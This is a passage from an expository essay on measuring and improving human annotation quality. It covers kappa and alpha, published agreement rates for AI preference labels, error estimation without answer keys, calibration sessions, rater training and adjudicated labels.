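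If an attentive annotator and the expert would each choose the more popular answer 70% of the time on every pair, c is 0.16. A fully attentive annotator then agrees with the expert on 58% of pairs, and one who is attentive 80% of the time agrees on 56.4%. Telling them apart with risks of 5% and 10% would take about 8,000 audited pairs. If the annotator and the expert would each choose the popular answer 95% of the time, the agreement rates are 90.5% and 82.4%, and about 150 pairs are enough. Auditors can therefore check far fewer pairs if they choose ones with an obvious winner, but the result will show only whether the annotator was paying attention, not how well they judge close calls.

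## Agreement between annotators and what it measures

A team without an answer key can still have several people label the same items and count how often they agree. Agreement measures reliability. Whether it is also evidence of validity depends on why people disagree, which researchers still debate for preference labels.

### The coefficients

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. With three or more annotators, researchers usually count matching pairs of labels. If three annotators choose A, A and B, one of the three pairs matches, so agreement on that item is 33%.

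Two annotators who toss coins will still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both annotators kept their overall mix of labels but assigned them to items at random. To calculate p_e, one multiplies the two annotators' shares of items with each label, then adds the products. If both annotators pick the first answer half the time, p_e is 0.5, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

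For graded scores, Wang and colleagues use a weighted version whose penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two scores, so a disagreement between 1 and 3 carries four times the penalty of one between 1 and 2.

Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for three or more raters, with different definitions of its two parts. For N items with n labels each, where n_ik people gave item i the label k and p_k is the share of all labels that are k:

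p_o = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k n_ik(n_ik − 1) / (n(n − 1))

p_e = Σ_k p_k²

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between two labels on the same item, and D_e is the average distance between two labels picked at random from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses the distance, which can be 0 or 1 for unordered labels or a squared difference for scores. Alpha also works when some raters skipped items. *HelpSteer2* uses Cohen's kappa because its roughly 1,000 annotators rarely labelled the same items, although alpha suits such gaps better.

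The coefficients can differ on the same labels. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of responses in dementia-care conversations. Their agreement was 0.52 by Fleiss' kappa and 0.59 by alpha. Alpha calculated with unordered labels would also have been about 0.52, so the higher figure probably comes from counting a tie as halfway between the two preferences.

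### When nearly every item gets the same label

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 messages and each flag 2, with no overlap. They agree on 96 messages. Chance alone would give 96.08% agreement (0.98² + 0.02²), so kappa is about −0.02. If each had flagged 50 messages and they had differed on 4, agreement would again be 96%, but kappa would be 0.92.

The low kappa in the first case reflects a real problem, because the reviewers don't agree at all about which messages are bad. But when almost all labels are the same, a single item can also make kappa drop sharply. On one check in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how models use what they remember about a user, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. Agreement was 99.5% and kappa was 0. On another check, both accepted all 400 items, so kappa was undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. A set with one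 rejected item, or none, can't show whether two people would reject the same things.

*TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a larger audit. Software inserted faults into records of household tasks and labelled each one. Three people then checked a sample of the labels, along with some fault-free records. Of their 470 verdicts, 461 confirmed the label, 9 were "uncertain" and none rejected it. Where more than one person had checked a record, raw agreement ranged from 90% to 100%, but Fleiss' kappa for a session could be as low as 0.45. The researchers attribute the low kappas to nearly all the verdicts being the same, and treat raw agreement as the main evidence that the labels are reliable.

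The paper is right that a kappa of 0.45 doesn't show the labels are bad here, but raw agreement doesn't show they are good either. A person who clicked "correct" every time without reading would have matched 98.1% of the verdicts. The paper reports no deliberately wrong labels among those the raters saw, so the audit can't measure how often raters catch wrong labels. The team could have measured this by swapping the labels on 50 records and counting how many of the swaps the raters rejected.

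Reporting agreement separately for each label helps when problems are rare. The two reviewers with 100 messages made 196 "pass" decisions between them, and the other reviewer agreed with 192. They made 4 "flag" decisions, and the other reviewer agreed with none.

### Published rates for preference labels

Agreement has been low in preference labelling from the start. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators at Scale AI picked the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, but they agreed with the annotators only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other. Even the client's own researchers often disagreed about the right choice, which made it harder for the vendor to control quality.

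Later projects mostly compared two texts at a time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons in the training data, and researchers agreed with one another about as often. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports 72.6% agreement among the people who labelled its training data. A second group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test selected for sensitivity to harmful content and to different groups' preferences, so it would not necessarily have made people agree more often.

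Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, which it describes as poor. This figure isn't directly comparable with the rates of agreement among annotators. The team had chosen its crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing and largely let them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant.

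Recent agreement rates vary much more with the question. For *GDPval* (2025), experts compared finished pieces of work from their own occupations, typically spending over an hour on each comparison, and agreed 71% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who had passed two attention checks judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. They agreed 56% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. In *MKA* (2026), three experts decided whether work met explicit pass-or-fail criteria, mostly about facts, numbers and structure, and agreed 99.8% of the time.

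*STATe-of-Thoughts* also reports that a language model matched the human majority 72% of the time, and compares this with the 56% agreement between individual annotators. This comparison favours the model, because a majority's judgement is steadier than any one person's. A fairer benchmark is the share of annotators who agreed with the majority, which averaged 65%.

Some of the highest published agreement rates come from filtered data. In *HelpSteer2*, weighted kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team kept the three closest scores for each answer and the vendor reviewed the work. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues report 0.890 after filtering. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used all the original HelpSteer2 annotations and inferred from the scores which answer each annotator preferred. Weighted kappa was 0.389, and in MultiPref, another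 preference dataset, it was 0.268.

Some of the improvement may reflect the removal of careless work, but the selection rule would raise agreement even among people who had not read the answers. Suppose five people toss coins to choose between two answers. At least three of them must make the same choice, so keeping the three closest labels always produces 100% agreement. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale or with fewer than five people, but the rule still raises agreement. Kappa calculated before filtering is therefore the better guide to how reliably people judged.

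### If every disagreement were a mistake

A simple model turns an agreement rate into an error rate. Suppose one of two answers is truly better, and each annotator picks the wrong one with probability e, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives e = ½(1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)). At 73% agreement, each person would be wrong about 16% of the time. Applied to the published rates, the formula gives:

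| Source | Who made the choices | Agreement | Implied error per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Annotators | 72% | 17% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Annotators of the training data | 72.6% | 16% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 25% |
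| *GDPval* | Experts in the occupation | 71% | 18% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Annotators who passed attention checks | 56% | 33% |
| *MKA* | Experts applying explicit criteria | 99.8% | 0.1% |

The third row assumes that researchers and crowdworkers were equally likely to be wrong. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would have been wrong 37% of the time.

Under this model, extra labels are worth paying for. If each person is wrong 16% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 7% of the time and a majority of five about 3%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* allows a rough test. Single annotators agreed with researchers on 72% of a set of comparisons, and majorities of three agreed with them on 77%, compared with the 78% the model predicts.

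That result is evidence against one alternative, in which people are unanimous about some pairs and split evenly on the rest. In that case, a majority would agree with researchers no more often than a single annotator does, so the rate would have stayed at 72%. But the result doesn't show whether annotators disagree because of mistakes or because of differences in taste. The agreement rates would be exactly the same if about a sixth of people, a different sixth each time, really preferred the less popular summary in each pair.

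### Mistakes or differences

Treating disagreement as error makes most sense when somebody has set a standard. A client that buys moderation writes the rules, and two moderators who reach opposite decisions on the same post can't both have followed them. Similarly, two annotators who disagree about whether a program runs or a date is correct can't both be right. The near-perfect agreement in *MKA* suggests that people can apply an explicit standard very consistently. But explicit criteria might not remove disagreement about which of two good reports is better, because people could still disagree about which criteria matter most.

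Zhang and colleagues argue that disagreements between annotators reflect real differences in preference. They studied pairs of answers on which annotators had made different choices, excluding pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. These disputed pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and noted possible causes, often more than one per pair. The most common was length, which they noted in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In one example, a person asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Other possible causes were vague requests, formatting, and whether and how a model should refuse. They also noted factual errors and similar faults in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

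The authors conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste. Their examples are persuasive, but their percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, even when everybody agrees on them, so a reader looking for a reasonable cause of disagreement will usually find one. That reader also can't tell from the answers whether an annotator clicked without reading. The authors agreed with each other only moderately about the causes, with kappas just under 0.6.

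Asking the same person twice is a better test of whether annotators disagree because of slips or because of taste. If people agree with each other 73% of the time and independent slips cause all the disagreement, each person would also repeat their own earlier choice 73% of the time. If the disagreement came entirely from settled differences in taste, they would repeat it every time.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. This suggests that much of what looks like disagreement between people is inconsistency in each person's own judgements, at least for close calls. The study is too small to show how much, because the margin of error would be about 11 points even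 if the comparisons were independent. People could choose "about the same", so some changes were probably to or from a tie.

Some differences between people are nevertheless systematic. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). People who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model allowed traits to interact. These figures are best read as a lower limit on the share that comes from stable differences, because two people with the same age, education and politics can still hold firmly different views.

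### Whether there was a preference to record

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should first ask whether an annotator had a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which Converse found that people's answers to some political questions barely correlated with their own earlier answers. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of response. An annotator may have no view and answer anyway (a "non-attitude"), construct a view on the spot from whatever stands out, or misunderstand the task.

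Consistency diagnostics test whether a person's answer stays the same when it should. A team can show the same item again later, reword it, swap the order of the two answers, or compare a person's ratings of different items that involve the same value. These tests don't detect when two people consistently read "helpful" differently, one as "informative" and the other as "emotionally supportive". Detecting that takes interviews or statistical comparisons between groups, and clearer instructions would probably fix it.

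The authors applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same friendly response to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Those shares apply only to cases selected for inconsistency. The classification also relied on the researchers' reading of each exchange, in which a careless click on the greeting would look the same as having no opinion.

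To test rewording, they used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. It is hard to defend both scores. But they used only three pairs, and a single researcher decided how the prompts in each pair compared.

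The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. The analysis grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and used no repeated or reworded prompts. For each person and theme, it divided the variance of that person's ratings within the theme by the variance of equally large random sets of the same person's ratings. It treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency. On average, people's ratios were below 1, so most were not rating at random. The half with the lower ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

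This ratio is a questionable measure of consistency. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should often score two prompts on the same theme differently. A rater who gave every prompt about children a 90 would look very consistent on that theme. The 13-point gap may therefore mean that people who judge by topic are stricter than those who judge each request on its details.

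The authors counted flips by repeatedly drawing five annotators and classing each prompt by whether most of them put it above or below 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the class of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The headline figure is probably the sum of the two, 28 prompts or 18.7%, so filtering alone probably flipped about 11%.

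Both figures show that the choice of annotators can decide how a team labels borderline prompts, of which PluriHarms contains unusually many. Neither figure shows that the filtered labels are better, because there is no answer key and any split between strict and lenient raters would also flip labels. If one half of the annotators rates everything higher, some prompts near 50 will cross that threshold. The paper says that nobody has yet tested whether such filtering improves a reward model. Its case for planting repeated items in preference work is stronger than this result, and it estimates that a light version would add 5% to 10% to the cost.

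### Agreement with an auditor

Miguel, the moderator in Phoenix, complained that his accuracy score only measured how often he agreed with an auditor. This is still an agreement rate, even though an auditor's verdict looks more like an answer key than a fellow annotator's does. The score can overstate a moderator's accuracy if the auditor makes the same mistakes, and understate it if the auditor makes different ones.

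Suppose moderators agree with auditors on 92 of 100 decisions. If the auditors are wrong 3% of the time, independently of the moderators, the moderators' true accuracy is about 94.7%, because some of the disagreements are auditor errors. If instead the auditors are right about all 8 disagreements, but both groups misread the same rule and get 5 of the 92 agreed decisions wrong, the moderators' true accuracy is 87%. Shared mistakes are likely when moderators and auditors learn from the same training and guidelines.

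The standard could also be unclear. Newton reports that Facebook's moderators had to consult public rules, longer internal guidelines and a 15,000-word document of further commentary, and that clarifications arrived almost daily. A moderator and an auditor could therefore disagree because they relied on different documents.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's errors and the correct labels at the same time. A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose three people label items as good or bad, and each has a single error rate that applies to both kinds of item. If their errors are independent, the agreement A₁₂ between the first two satisfies:

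2A₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

The other two pairs give two more equations, and three equations are enough to find the three error rates. If the first and second raters agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%, their error rates are 10%, 20% and 30% respectively. Two raters give only one equation for two unknowns, so the earlier calculation had to assume that both had the same error rate.

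The full Dawid–Skene model gives each rater a table of error rates, so that somebody who misses many bad items but rarely flags good ones doesn't look the same as somebody with the opposite habit. The calculation usually starts by treating the majority label as correct. It then estimates each rater's table from those labels, and uses the tables to work out how likely each item is to be bad:

P(bad | labels) ∝ P(bad) × P(label 1 | bad) × P(label 2 | bad) × …

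The last calculation needed for the comparison is the same product for "good". The new probabilities then replace the majority labels, and the two steps are repeated until the numbers barely change. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation.

Weighting labels by rater accuracy can reverse a majority vote. Suppose a rater who is right 95% of the time flags an item, and two raters who are right 60% of the time pass it. If half of all items are bad, the odds that this one is bad are (0.95/0.05) ÷ (0.6/0.4)², or about 8 to 1. If only 2% of items are bad, the chance that this one is bad is only about 15%. A team that wants to catch most bad items should still re-examine items like this, even though they are probably good.

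The method fails badly when raters share mistakes. Suppose two reviewers learned from the same faulty guide and are wrong together on 26% of items, while a third is always right. The pair agree with each other on every item and with the third reviewer on 74% of items. The equations then give an error rate of zero for the pair and 26% for the third reviewer. They also have a mirror-image solution in which everybody is usually wrong, so using the method requires assuming that raters do better than chance.

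The model also assumes that each item has one correct label and that all items of the same kind are equally hard. With preference data, it would give an annotator with unusual but settled tastes a high error rate and little influence. More elaborate models can add a difficulty level for each item or separate groups of annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these models but object that extra noise parameters don't distinguish a response with no preference behind it from one that depends on wording, and that the two need different treatment.

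Sometimes the labels alone can't show which explanation is right, however many there are. Cai and Li, who use expectation-maximisation to estimate chatbot users' attentiveness, give an example. Suppose a user who sees answers from two models picks the first model's answer 60% of the time. The user may be fully attentive, with the first model better on 60% of questions. Or the first model may always be better, with the user paying attention only a fifth of the time. Both explanations predict the same labels. Cai and Li suggest ruling out implausibly large gaps between the models, or having experts label a few dozen comparisons to measure the gap, which would create a small answer key.

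## Calibration sessions

Audits and agreement rates only measure how people judge. To change how they judge, contact centres hold calibration sessions, in which auditors score the same calls separately, compare their scores and agree on how to apply the form. AI teams do much the same when annotators label a practice batch, discuss their differences and revise the guidelines. People usually end up agreeing about the items they have just discussed, but it is harder to find out whether they judge later items any better.

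### How a session runs

*Call Calibration* (Beres, 2012), a US government guide for contact centres, recommends sending the team five or six recorded calls in advance and setting aside at least an hour to discuss them. Beres gives no advice on choosing the calls, and a random draw would often waste the hour. If 5% of calls contain a critical error, six random calls will contain none about 74% of the time. It is better for a facilitator to pick calls that the team will probably disagree about, plus one or two ordinary ones to show whether anybody finds errors that aren't there. Scores on calls chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often auditors agree in normal work.

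Each auditor scores the calls alone, on the same form. NICE CXone's *Calibrate Forms and Evaluations* describes how a manager can use software to send one call and one form to several auditors and then compare their scores. The auditors can see that the task is a calibration, so they may take more care than in their ordinary work.

The team then compares scores. COPC appoints an expert in that line of business, either a person or a group, as the "gauge" and treats the gauge's scores as the standard. Beres's procedure has no expert and only limits how far the scores may differ. A new team might aim for overall scores within five points, or 10%, of each other (the two are equal only on a 50-point form), and tighten the limit in later sessions. Suppose three auditors give a call 88, 90 and 91 out of 100, and an expert gives it 70 because the call handler never checked the caller's identity.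 The auditors would meet the five-point limit even though all three missed the most serious error in the call.

Overall scores can also hide disagreement. One auditor might deduct ten points for the missed identity check while a second auditor deducts ten for a cold tone, and both would arrive at 90. The team has to compare the forms line by line to notice this.

Participants take turns summarising a call and explaining where it lost points, and the facilitator asks the others to explain their scores. Beres writes that the team need not agree on a final score, as long as everybody understands the criteria and applies them consistently afterwards. Under the guide's ground rules, participants should be able to give opinions without fear of retribution, but the facilitator should also identify and warn anyone who scores by personal standards. An auditor who thinks the agreed standard is wrong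 might therefore reasonably keep quiet.

If auditors agreed about what happened on the call but read the form differently, the form needs to change. "Showed empathy" might become "acknowledged the problem before asking for the account number", which two people can check against a recording. The facilitator writes down each decision and sends it to everyone who took part. NICE CXone recommends refining the form when scores differ widely, and suggests testing a new form in a calibration session before using it in regular audits.

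The last step is to score again, but auditors who rescore the calls they have just discussed will mostly remember the answers. Klein's *Inter-Rater Reliability Training Exercises for CATI Supervisors* describes a better arrangement at the University of Wisconsin Survey Center, where 15 raters monitored telephone interviewers. Each quarter began with a benchmark, an interview that every rater scored alone before any discussion. The raters then held a group session, listened to live interviews in rotating pairs, and scored a second benchmark to show whether reliability had improved. Klein reports strong support from supervisors but gives no benchmark results.

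### Agreeing with each other and with the customer

COPC's manual for managers distinguishes calibration among auditors, which is done in the meeting just described, from calibration with the customer's point of view. The latter depends on the questions on the form, and a meeting of auditors can't achieve it because none of them is the customer.

COPC recommends running a special customer survey every 6 to 12 months to decide what belongs on the form. The survey covers many aspects of the service, and an analyst uses multiple regression to estimate how strongly each is associated with overall satisfaction. COPC expects solving the customer's problem to matter in nearly every operation. Customers resent rudeness, but politeness beyond the minimum they expect doesn't make them more satisfied.

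Suppose a form gives 40 of its 100 points to greeting customers by name, thanking them for their patience and reading out a closing script. Auditors can learn to score these points almost identically, but the total may still have little to do with whether customers got what they needed. Further sessions would only make auditors more consistent at measuring the wrong things. A client can test for this by matching audited calls to the same customers' survey answers. If customers whose calls scored above 95 are no happier than those whose calls scored below 80, the client should review the form before holding more sessions. COPC's *Customer Experience* lists quality scores that don't align with customer satisfaction among the common pitfalls that COPC helps clients solve.

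However, customers can't judge every part of the form. A customer who gets a quick refund may be pleased that the call handler skipped the identity check. The parts that cover legal and policy requirements need a different standard, such as a compliance officer's reading of the rules.

Professionals' judgements may also be consistent without being valid. *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality* (Ryder, Carey and colleagues, 2022) studied the US Veterans Health Administration, where clinicians review one another's cases. A facility's findings closely tracked its findings from the previous year but were not associated with its quality metrics. This fits the idea that each facility had settled into its own habits of judgement, but it doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong, because the metrics depend on much besides the cases under review.

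### Training raters against an expert's scores

The best evidence on whether such sessions work comes from performance appraisal, where managers rate staff. One method used there, frame-of-reference training, is very close to a calibration session with a gauge. A trainer explains each aspect of the job and what good and bad performance on it look like. Trainees then rate a fictitious employee, justify their ratings, and discuss how these differ from the correct ratings, which a group of experts set in advance.

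*Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) cites two meta-analyses of how rater training affects accuracy, meaning closeness to experts' ratings. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) found an effect of d = 0.83, where d is the difference between the trained and untrained groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included over four times as many studies and found d = 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters at d = 0.83, and about 69% at d = 0.50. The later figure is safer to plan with. Roch and colleagues also found that the gain depends on how researchers define accuracy. The gain was among the largest when they measured how well ratings follow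 the true differences between people on each aspect of the job, which is encouraging for comparison work such as preference labelling.

Telling raters about common biases, such as leniency or the influence of first impressions, seems less useful. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that this kind of training reduces the biases it covers but can make ratings less accurate. This may be because raters who worry about being lenient mark down work that deserves a high score. In their own experiments, with 85 students and 42 employees, a course that combined several kinds of training brought ratings of job tasks closest to the experts'. The student groups had only 15 to 19 members each, and students chose their own sessions, so the groups may have differed from the start.

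*Rater training*, an experiment in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, separated the effects of the parts of frame-of-reference training. Practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. The training content raised agreement between raters but did not make them more accurate than a control group. A team that measured only agreement would have mistaken the training content for the part that improved accuracy. This suggests that calibration sessions should spend less time presenting the rules and more time scoring examples and explaining why a score was wrong.

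Even very short training can teach people what the points on a scale mean. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch either no video or an 11-minute video explaining the nine-point scale that the US National Institutes of Health uses to score grant proposals. The professors then scored four one-sentence descriptions of proposals, such as one that is strong but has at least one moderate weakness. Those who watched the video chose the correct score 74% of the time, against 35% for the others. Their reliability was also higher, at 0.89 against 0.61 on a measure where 1 is perfect, though both figures are imprecise because there were only four descriptions. Untrained professors were too generous to the weaker proposals, and professors who had served on review panels did no better than those who had not.

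This is close to the easiest possible test, because the descriptions came word for word from the official scale, which the video had just explained. Nobody had to read a proposal and decide how serious its weaknesses were. Sattler and colleagues acknowledge that their results probably show a best case.

The record is much weaker for complex judgements. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) reviewed 14 controlled studies of training for doctors who assess trainees. Ten found no effect and four found a positive effect. None of the four studies of technical skills, such as suturing, found an improvement, including a trial that compared surgeons who watched a frame-of-reference video with surgeons who did not, 47 in all. But several studies were too small to detect a moderate effect, and one compared just eight surgeons, who were already consistent without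 training. The only trial that the reviewers considered high quality gave doctors a four-day workshop and found that they agreed more with each other afterwards, and still did eight months later.

Together, these studies make it likely that practice with feedback brings ratings closer to an expert's, by a moderate amount on average and by much less when the training is a video about a difficult skill. The studies assume that the expert is right, which is reasonable when the question is what a 5 means on an official scale, but much less so when it is which of two good answers a user would prefer.

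### How groups drift apart

Klein notes two drawbacks of the Wisconsin sessions. Group dynamics can discourage some people from taking part. Raters who work in pairs also come to agree with each other but not necessarily with the other raters, and this can happen in larger groups too.

Suppose two teams of five moderators each discuss the same post. On the first team, three people want to remove it and two want to keep it. On the second, two want to remove it and three want to keep it. Before the discussion, 40% of the pairs within each team agree, as do 48% of the pairs with one person from each team. If the minority on each team adopts the majority's view, agreement within the teams rises to 100% and agreement between them falls to zero. Each team leader would report a successful session, although whether the post stays up now depends entirely on which team receives it.

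Researchers have observed a milder version of this in reviews of grant proposals and scientific papers. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier studies in which separate groups discussed the same submission. Discussion increased agreement within each group, but agreement between groups did not increase and often fell. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* describes a similar result for reviews of the quality of hospital care.

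It isn't clear what causes this. One possibility is that the first speaker sways the group, which Stelmakh and colleagues tested at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. For 1,544 borderline papers, they randomly chose whether to ask the most positive or the most negative reviewer to open the discussion, then asked the other to contribute. They found no evidence that the opener's opinion influenced the final decision. These reviewers wrote online without knowing each other's names, so the result may not hold for a meeting where the boss speaks first.

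Seeing other people's scores may be enough to make reviewers change their own. The anonymity paper describes an experiment in which researchers showed reviewers scores from made-up reviewers. The real reviewers changed their own scores 47% of the time. They lowered 64% of scores that had started high but raised only 24% of those that had started low. If call auditors behave the same way, discussion could make a team stricter as well as more uniform.

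A facilitator can reduce the pressure to agree by collecting all scores before anybody speaks and by having the most senior person speak last. Neither measure shows whether separate teams have begun to score differently. To find out, a vendor with offices in Manila and Kraków needs to give both offices the same new items to score, then calculate agreement between the offices as well as within them.

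### Adjudicated labels

In many annotation projects, a small group labels a pilot batch, the team rewrites any instructions that confused people, and annotators then label the real items. When annotators disagree, they may discuss the item until they agree on a label, which is called adjudication.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, used adjudicated labels to check software that looks for errors in the work of research agents, AI systems that search the web and write reports. Two annotators independently labelled 20 records of the agents' work, split into about 8,800 small units such as single claims and actions. Their kappa was 0.83. They then resolved their disagreements through discussion, "bringing the agreement to 1.0", and the team used the resulting labels to improve the software over three rounds.

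The kappa of 0.83 is informative, but the final 1.0 was guaranteed because the annotators discussed each disagreement until none was left. The team was therefore right to report the earlier figure. With two possible labels per unit, a kappa of 0.83 would mean roughly 750 disagreements if both labels were equally common, or 270 if one of them applied to a tenth of the units. To find out whether the discussion had also made the annotators more consistent, the team would have needed to give them new records to label separately.

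Adjudication can still produce better labels if the annotator who is right wins most of the arguments. Suppose two annotators are each wrong on 5% of items, independently, and each item has two possible labels. They will disagree on 9.5% of items and share the wrong label on 0.25%. Discussion won't correct the shared errors, because nobody raises those items. The table shows the error rate after they have discussed every disagreement.

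| How often the correct label wins the discussion | Error rate of the final labels | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.25% | 100% |
| 80% of the time | 2.15% | 100% |
| Half the time | 5% | 100% |

In the last row, the more confident annotator might be winning every disagreement without being right more often. If so, the team has paid for two annotators and a meeting, but its labels are only as accurate as one annotator's.

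Beher, Treml and Wintle (2025), in *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, followed this process more closely than most. Beher and four paid students classified published papers on conservation decisions by 23 features, such as the type of threat to a species. They tested the scheme on five papers and revised it where the students reported difficulties, then rated 21 papers over six rounds. After each round of independent work, they discussed every disagreement. The first discussion took more than three hours for a single paper. They cut this to about an hour by sending a list of disagreements beforehand, so people could recheck the text and correct obvious slips.

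Average agreement between Beher and the students rose from 45% before discussion to 88% after it. Most of the disagreements came from slips, such as an unticked box, a wrong code number or an overlooked passage. Some came from the categories themselves. Raters classified mangroves as a species, as trees or as an ecosystem, and none of these choices seems careless.

Beher and colleagues treat each changed code as a corrected error, and they take Beher's low rate of changes, a little over 10%, as a sign of good coding. But Beher ran the project and led the discussions, and the agreement figure compares each student with Beher, so students who deferred to Beher would have produced the same pattern. Deference probably explains only part of the rise in agreement, because anyone can see whether a box should have been ticked, but the study can't separate deference from the correction of errors.

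The researchers found no sign that error rates or initial agreement improved over the six rounds. Discussion corrected errors on the papers discussed but had no measurable effect on later ones. The researchers suggest that the papers varied too much for people to learn from them, and that most mistakes were attention lapses that training doesn't cure. If such lapses are also the main problem in an annotation project, the budget might be better spent on second labels, which catch them on every item, than on meetings. A session with an expert is the better remedy when everyone has misread the guidelines in the same way, because second labels would repeat the mistake.

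A team can also require labellers to show that they have learned the standard before their labels count. *Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System* reports an example from a programme for parents. Trainees rated videos of sessions until they had completed at least six and their average reliability with a lead rater exceeded 0.70. They worked alone only after that, with regular checks. One trainee never reached the standard and contributed no ratings.

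### Preference pairs with no agreed answer

Beher's team reminded raters that they didn't have to agree, asked them for evidence from the text, and recorded any remaining disagreement as genuine. That procedure suits preference data better than one designed to produce a single score.

Suppose three annotators in a calibration session compare two answers to the question of why bread goes stale. Both answers explain it correctly, and the second adds storage tips, including keeping bread in the fridge. The first annotator picks the second answer because it is more complete. Another picks the first answer because it is shorter. The third also picks the first answer, but because bread goes stale faster in a fridge. After hearing this, the first annotator may want to switch. If so, the session has corrected a slip.

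Without the tip about the fridge, the annotators who care about completeness would still disagree with those who care about brevity, and neither group would have missed anything. If the client has decided that its chatbot should give short answers, the facilitator should put that in the guidelines, and annotators should follow it whatever their own taste. If the client wants to know what users like, both labels should stand. A rule about length would then raise agreement, but the reward model would learn the facilitator's taste instead of the users'.

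A preference session therefore needs different records from a session about calls. The team should save each annotator's original choice permanently and store any revised choice separately, with the reason for the change. Only the original choices should count towards agreement. The facilitator should ask for reasons before revealing how the votes split, because reviewers readily changed their scores after seeing invented ones. When the choice between two answers is a matter of taste, no expert can set the standard. The closest equivalent to COPC's calibration with the customer is to compare the annotators' choices with those of a sample of users who did not attend the session. This comparison is useful because a group of annotators could easily come to prefer long, neatly formatted answers that users don't want.

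Teams can also combine choices without any discussion. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025) asked four experts to compare short reports, each with a chart and a written insight, with no verifiable right answer. They merged the choices into a consensus ranking, then compared it with the rankings a language model produced under three sets of scoring instructions of differing strictness, and chose the set that came closest. The experts' agreement, measured by Kendall's W, ranged from 0.51 to 0.65. W is 1 when everybody gives the same ranking and averages 0.25 when four people rank at random. Without ties, the experts' values imply an average correlation between two experts' rankings of about 0.35 to 0.53. The consensus fairly summarises these four people, but a model that follows it could still differ considerably from any one of them. Keeping the individual rankings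 lets a later team see those differences.

### A trial that would settle the matter

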